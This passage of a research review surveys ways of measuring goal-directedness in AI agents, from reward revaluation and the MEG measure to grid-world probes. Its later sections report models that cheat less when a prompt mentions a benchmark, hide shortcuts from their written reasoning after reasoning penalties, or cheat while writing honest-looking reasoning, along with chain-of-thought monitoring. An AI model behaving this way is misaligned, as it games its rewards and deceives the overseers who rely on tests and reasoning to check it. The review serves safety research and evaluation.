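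A measure of this dependence can still help predict whether an agent will succeed. Jia tested how well six models found the file that needed editing in each of 300 software problems. A statistical model used measures such as the agent's confidence to predict which attempts would succeed. It ranked a successful attempt above an unsuccessful one 87.3% of the time, and 93.5% of the time once Jia added the dependence score.

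Feher da Silva and Hare showed that a planner with mistaken beliefs can look partly habitual, so researchers need to check separately that the agent understands the task. Before the test, they can ask a language model what each action leads to and what each outcome is now worth. They can also offer it the outcomes directly, much as psychologists check that a rat refuses the devalued food. If the agent still picks the devalued outcome, it has not taken in the change, and its failure in the main test is not evidence of habit.

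An agent might also understand the change but be unable to respond. Researchers can check by giving the changed problem to a copy of the agent that never practised the old version. If the copy can't find the new route either, the problem may be too hard. If the copy succeeds where the practised agent fails, long practice is a better explanation for the failure.

Two further precautions follow from the human research. Researchers should first run their analysis on simulated agents of each kind, because the standard analysis of the two-step task misclassified several of them. They should also test a language model both with and without written reasoning. In Hardwick and colleagues' experiment, people showed their old habits only when they had to respond quickly, and answering without written reasoning might expose a model's habits in the same way.

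### How well does a goal predict behaviour?

When researchers don't have a changed version of the task, they can measure how well assuming that an agent is pursuing a certain goal predicts what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes such a measure, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

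The measure is called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a candidate goal $U$, it can be written as

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\beta}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t\left(\log\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\frac{1}{|A|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is an imaginary agent that pursues $U$ with a reliability set by $\beta$. At $\beta=0$ it acts at random, and as $\beta$ increases it takes the best action more often. The formula finds the $\beta$ that best predicts the real agent's actions and compares those predictions with random guesses among the $|A|$ available actions.

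Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and it goes to the side with cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's actual choice averages $0.8\log0.8+0.2\log0.2=-0.50$, while a prediction that gives each side a probability of 0.5 scores $\log0.5=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

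MacDermott and colleagues proved that multiplying all the rewards by the same number does not change an agent's goal-directedness score. An agent also scores zero for any goal that its actions can't affect. When researchers don't know the agent's goal, they can search a range of goals for the one with the highest score.

The researchers tried the measure on agents in a four-by-ten grid with a cliff along the top row. The agents' scores fell towards zero as they took more random moves. Scores for the true goal also fell when the goal covered more squares, because an agent could then reach it more easily by chance. But the score remained high when the method could search for other goals. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal containing only those squares predicted its behaviour better.

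MEG doesn't distinguish a planner from an agent with stored responses. A mouse that turns towards the smell of cheese out of habit would score 0.69, the same as one that predicts where each turn leads. Combining MEG with reward revaluation could help tell them apart. If the mouse becomes averse to cheese, its goal is now to avoid the cheese, and a habitual mouse that keeps running to it does as badly as possible at that goal.

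The standard measure would still give the habitual mouse 0.69, because it scores consistent failure at a goal the same as consistent success. MacDermott and colleagues suggest an alternative that makes the score negative when an agent does worse than chance. The habitual mouse would then score −0.69, and a mouse that now avoided the cheese would score 0.69.

Another of their proofs concerns goals about the distant future. If an agent can affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as highly for some goal about tomorrow as for its goal about next week. Researchers therefore don't have to wait a week to find evidence of the agent's goal, but they may struggle to tell whether the agent wants tomorrow's result for its own sake or as a step towards something else.

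The score depends heavily on which results researchers choose to measure. A language model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt would get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that text, which is not useful to know. If researchers overlook what an agent is pursuing, its score may be misleadingly low.

### Does a model make full use of its abilities?

An agent can pursue a goal as well as it is able to and still fail. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compared each model's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

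$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

Here $R$ is the model's reward on the task. Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16, and full use of its abilities would give 17. Its score is $(16-15)/(17-15)=0.5$. A score of 1 means the model does as well as its abilities allow, even if taller towers are possible.

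To estimate those abilities, Everitt and colleagues first tested each part of the task separately. The models could measure a block any number of times, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers recorded how accurately each model estimated one block's height when that was its only task. They then simulated an agent that made errors of the same size for every block and stacked the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

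Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In some tasks the models had to divide blocks into two towers of similar height, and in the hardest version they also had to measure the blocks and build the towers despite distractions and random errors. Most models underused their abilities on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using theirs fully.

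Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. The longer text did not explain the drop in performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when the task also included planning the arrangement. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but it still performed well below what its abilities allowed.

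Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness differently from psychologists, as a tendency to use one's abilities and resources to achieve a given goal. A model could score 1 because it had a well-practised habit of measuring everything several times. A planner might score poorly if its training had also rewarded finishing quickly, and the researchers acknowledge that such background goals could conflict with building the best tower.

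The measure is still a useful control for ability, but it assumes the model understands how the parts of the task fit together. The models almost always had the right general approach, although in some tasks the researchers had to prompt them to consider more than their first arrangement. The measure also assumes models try at least as hard on the separate parts as on the whole task. If a model tries less hard on the parts, the researchers will underestimate its abilities and its score will be too high.

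### A language model in a grid

Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with publicly available weights, a written map of a grid. The model had to reach a goal square one move at a time and could reason before each move. The grids were 7 to 15 squares across and had different numbers of walls.

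The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. The model succeeded every time it had to collect a key to open a door on the way to the goal.

The researchers then removed the door but left the now-useless key. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it collected the key in 17% of them. Of its suboptimal moves, 75% went towards the key. Some random mistakes would also have brought the model closer to the key, so this figure probably overstates the attraction. In another set of grids, two paths to the goal were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs and reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key.

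Arghal and colleagues suggested that the model had learned from text about games to associate keys with progress. This would resemble a habit, since the key attracts the model even though it leads to nothing. But the model might have wrongly believed that it needed the key. Asking the model whether the key was useful, or stating in the prompt that it was not, would help tell these explanations apart.

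The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. Before the model reasoned, a small neural network probe correctly labeled about three quarters of the squares, and a simpler linear probe did much worse. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but even in the largest grids the neural network probe placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. After the model reasoned, overall accuracy fell to about 60%.

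Another set of probes tried to predict the model's next ten moves:

| What the probe predicted correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% |
| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | lower than before reasoning |

Random guessing would get all five moves right about 0.1% of the time. Reasoning seems to have made the next move easier to read from the model's activity, but the map and the longer route harder to read. The model may no longer need a detailed map once it has chosen a move.

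Arghal and colleagues also used the reconstructed maps to separate poor choices from mistaken beliefs. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right if the reconstructed map had been accurate. They concluded that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But a mistake can also match an inaccurate map by chance, particularly in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. The model's moves matched the real grid more often than they matched the reconstructed one.

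There is little evidence that the model used the particular activity the probes read. Its choices changed only when the researchers altered the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the map or just before it gave its move. Changing a single layer where the probes had worked had no effect. The prompt already contained the whole map, so finding some of it in the model's activity is much weaker evidence of planning than changing a Sokoban network's plan and seeing the network follow the new one.

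### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no measure of goal-directedness is objective. A mouse that runs towards cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. These goals predict the same behaviour in most situations, and researchers can always divide them further. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore see a measure as showing how well a researcher's chosen description fits the mouse, not a property of the mouse itself.

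Looking inside an agent may not be enough to tell whether it is goal-directed. Two agents might pursue the same goal through different internal processes, and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. A mouse that searches for something yellow could reliably find cheese without representing cheese. El-Gaby and colleagues found that cells in the brains of mice tracked progress through a task, so the mice might not have needed a separate representation of the goal.

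To illustrate the difficulty, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks. They then used other networks to predict each one's task from its raw weights, and the predictions were no better than chance. This is weak evidence against probes in general, because networks can store the same solution in differently arranged weights. The Sokoban researchers instead probed each network's activity while it played.

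A good reply to the broader argument is that a measurement can depend on a choice of description and still be objective. A car's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the road, the speed is a matter of fact. Similarly, researchers can decide in advance to test whether a mouse wants cheese or yellow objects by putting cheese on one side and a yellow block on the other. They can answer that question from the result, even though they can't learn everything the mouse wants.

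Rajcic and Søgaard accept that existing measures may be useful if researchers are clear about their assumptions. Their argument is most worrying for safety when two goals differ only in situations nobody has thought to test. They recommend watching agents in realistic simulations, without assuming each agent contains a definite goal. This could reveal unexpected behaviour, but researchers would still have to decide which situations to simulate.

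### What watching an agent cannot reveal

Even a complete record of an agent's past behaviour may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new environment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, derived mathematical limits on such predictions. They assumed that a model of the world, which may be inaccurate, guides the agent's actions.

Goals are difficult to infer from behaviour because behaviour reflects both what an agent wants and what it believes. Suppose a delivery robot always visits a charging station before setting out. It may value having a full battery, or it may only want to deliver parcels and wrongly believe that every trip requires a full battery. Ordinary deliveries look the same in both cases, so an observer cannot tell them apart until someone gives the robot accurate information about the battery. A robot that values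 a full battery will then probably keep visiting the charger, while one that only wants to deliver parcels will stop.

Richens, Everitt and Abel's method for recovering an agent's beliefs requires giving the agent many different goals, so an observer who can only watch the agent cannot use this method.

Testing also becomes less informative if an agent behaves differently when it detects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, by the forum user peralice (2026), reports a small experiment in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did this. On a task designed to elicit cheating, the model cheated in 34% of runs normally, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The earlier Fable 5.1 cheated at about the same rate with and without the line (53% and 57%).

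The experiment changed only one line in one task, and peralice called the results very tentative. The experiment also does not show that Fable 5.2 predicted what would happen if testers caught it cheating. Training may have taught it to behave well whenever a prompt mentions a benchmark, which would make it a cue-based imitator in this respect. Either way, a researcher who told the model it was being tested would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats.

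### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written reasoning can provide evidence of goal-directedness that is missing from its actions. In it, the model may name the outcome it is aiming for, predict the results of several actions, and choose between them. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, researchers used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a more advanced model on coding tasks. GPT-4o detected cheating much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the model's actions and outputs.

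A model does not always act on what it writes. In one of Everitt and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but it took no more and built a poor arrangement. Someone who read only its reasoning might have thought it was more careful than it was.

Training can widen this gap. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The report's figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes, show what happened during training:

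| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the model's reasoning | fell by 61% |
| Signs of shortcuts in its solutions | rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them | rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

The model's solutions suggested that shortcuts had, if anything, become more common, though someone who read only its reasoning might have concluded that it was taking far fewer. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the number that the model took without mentioning them roughly quadrupled.

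Google compared this with a similar run that hid the model's reasoning from the part of training that applied the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty on its reasoning caused the change. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

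Other kinds of training can also make reasoning misleading. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models that learned to cheat during reward training. When the researchers also penalised them for moving too far from their earlier behaviour, the models learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem honestly. They may have done this because they could keep the penalty low by writing the same kind of reasoning as before and changing only the final solution.

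A model may also do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written steps. The Sokoban networks also planned without writing anything down, and researchers could find those plans only by examining their internal activity.

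Written reasoning is stronger evidence of planning when researchers show that the model's choice depends on it. They could change one prediction in the text, for example by replacing "this corridor leads to the laboratory" with "this corridor leads to the kitchen", and let the model continue. A model that uses the prediction should choose a different corridor if its goal is to reach the laboratory, but not if either room would meet its goal. If it takes the same corridor regardless of the goal, its choice probably didn't depend on the written reasoning, which is then poor evidence of planning.
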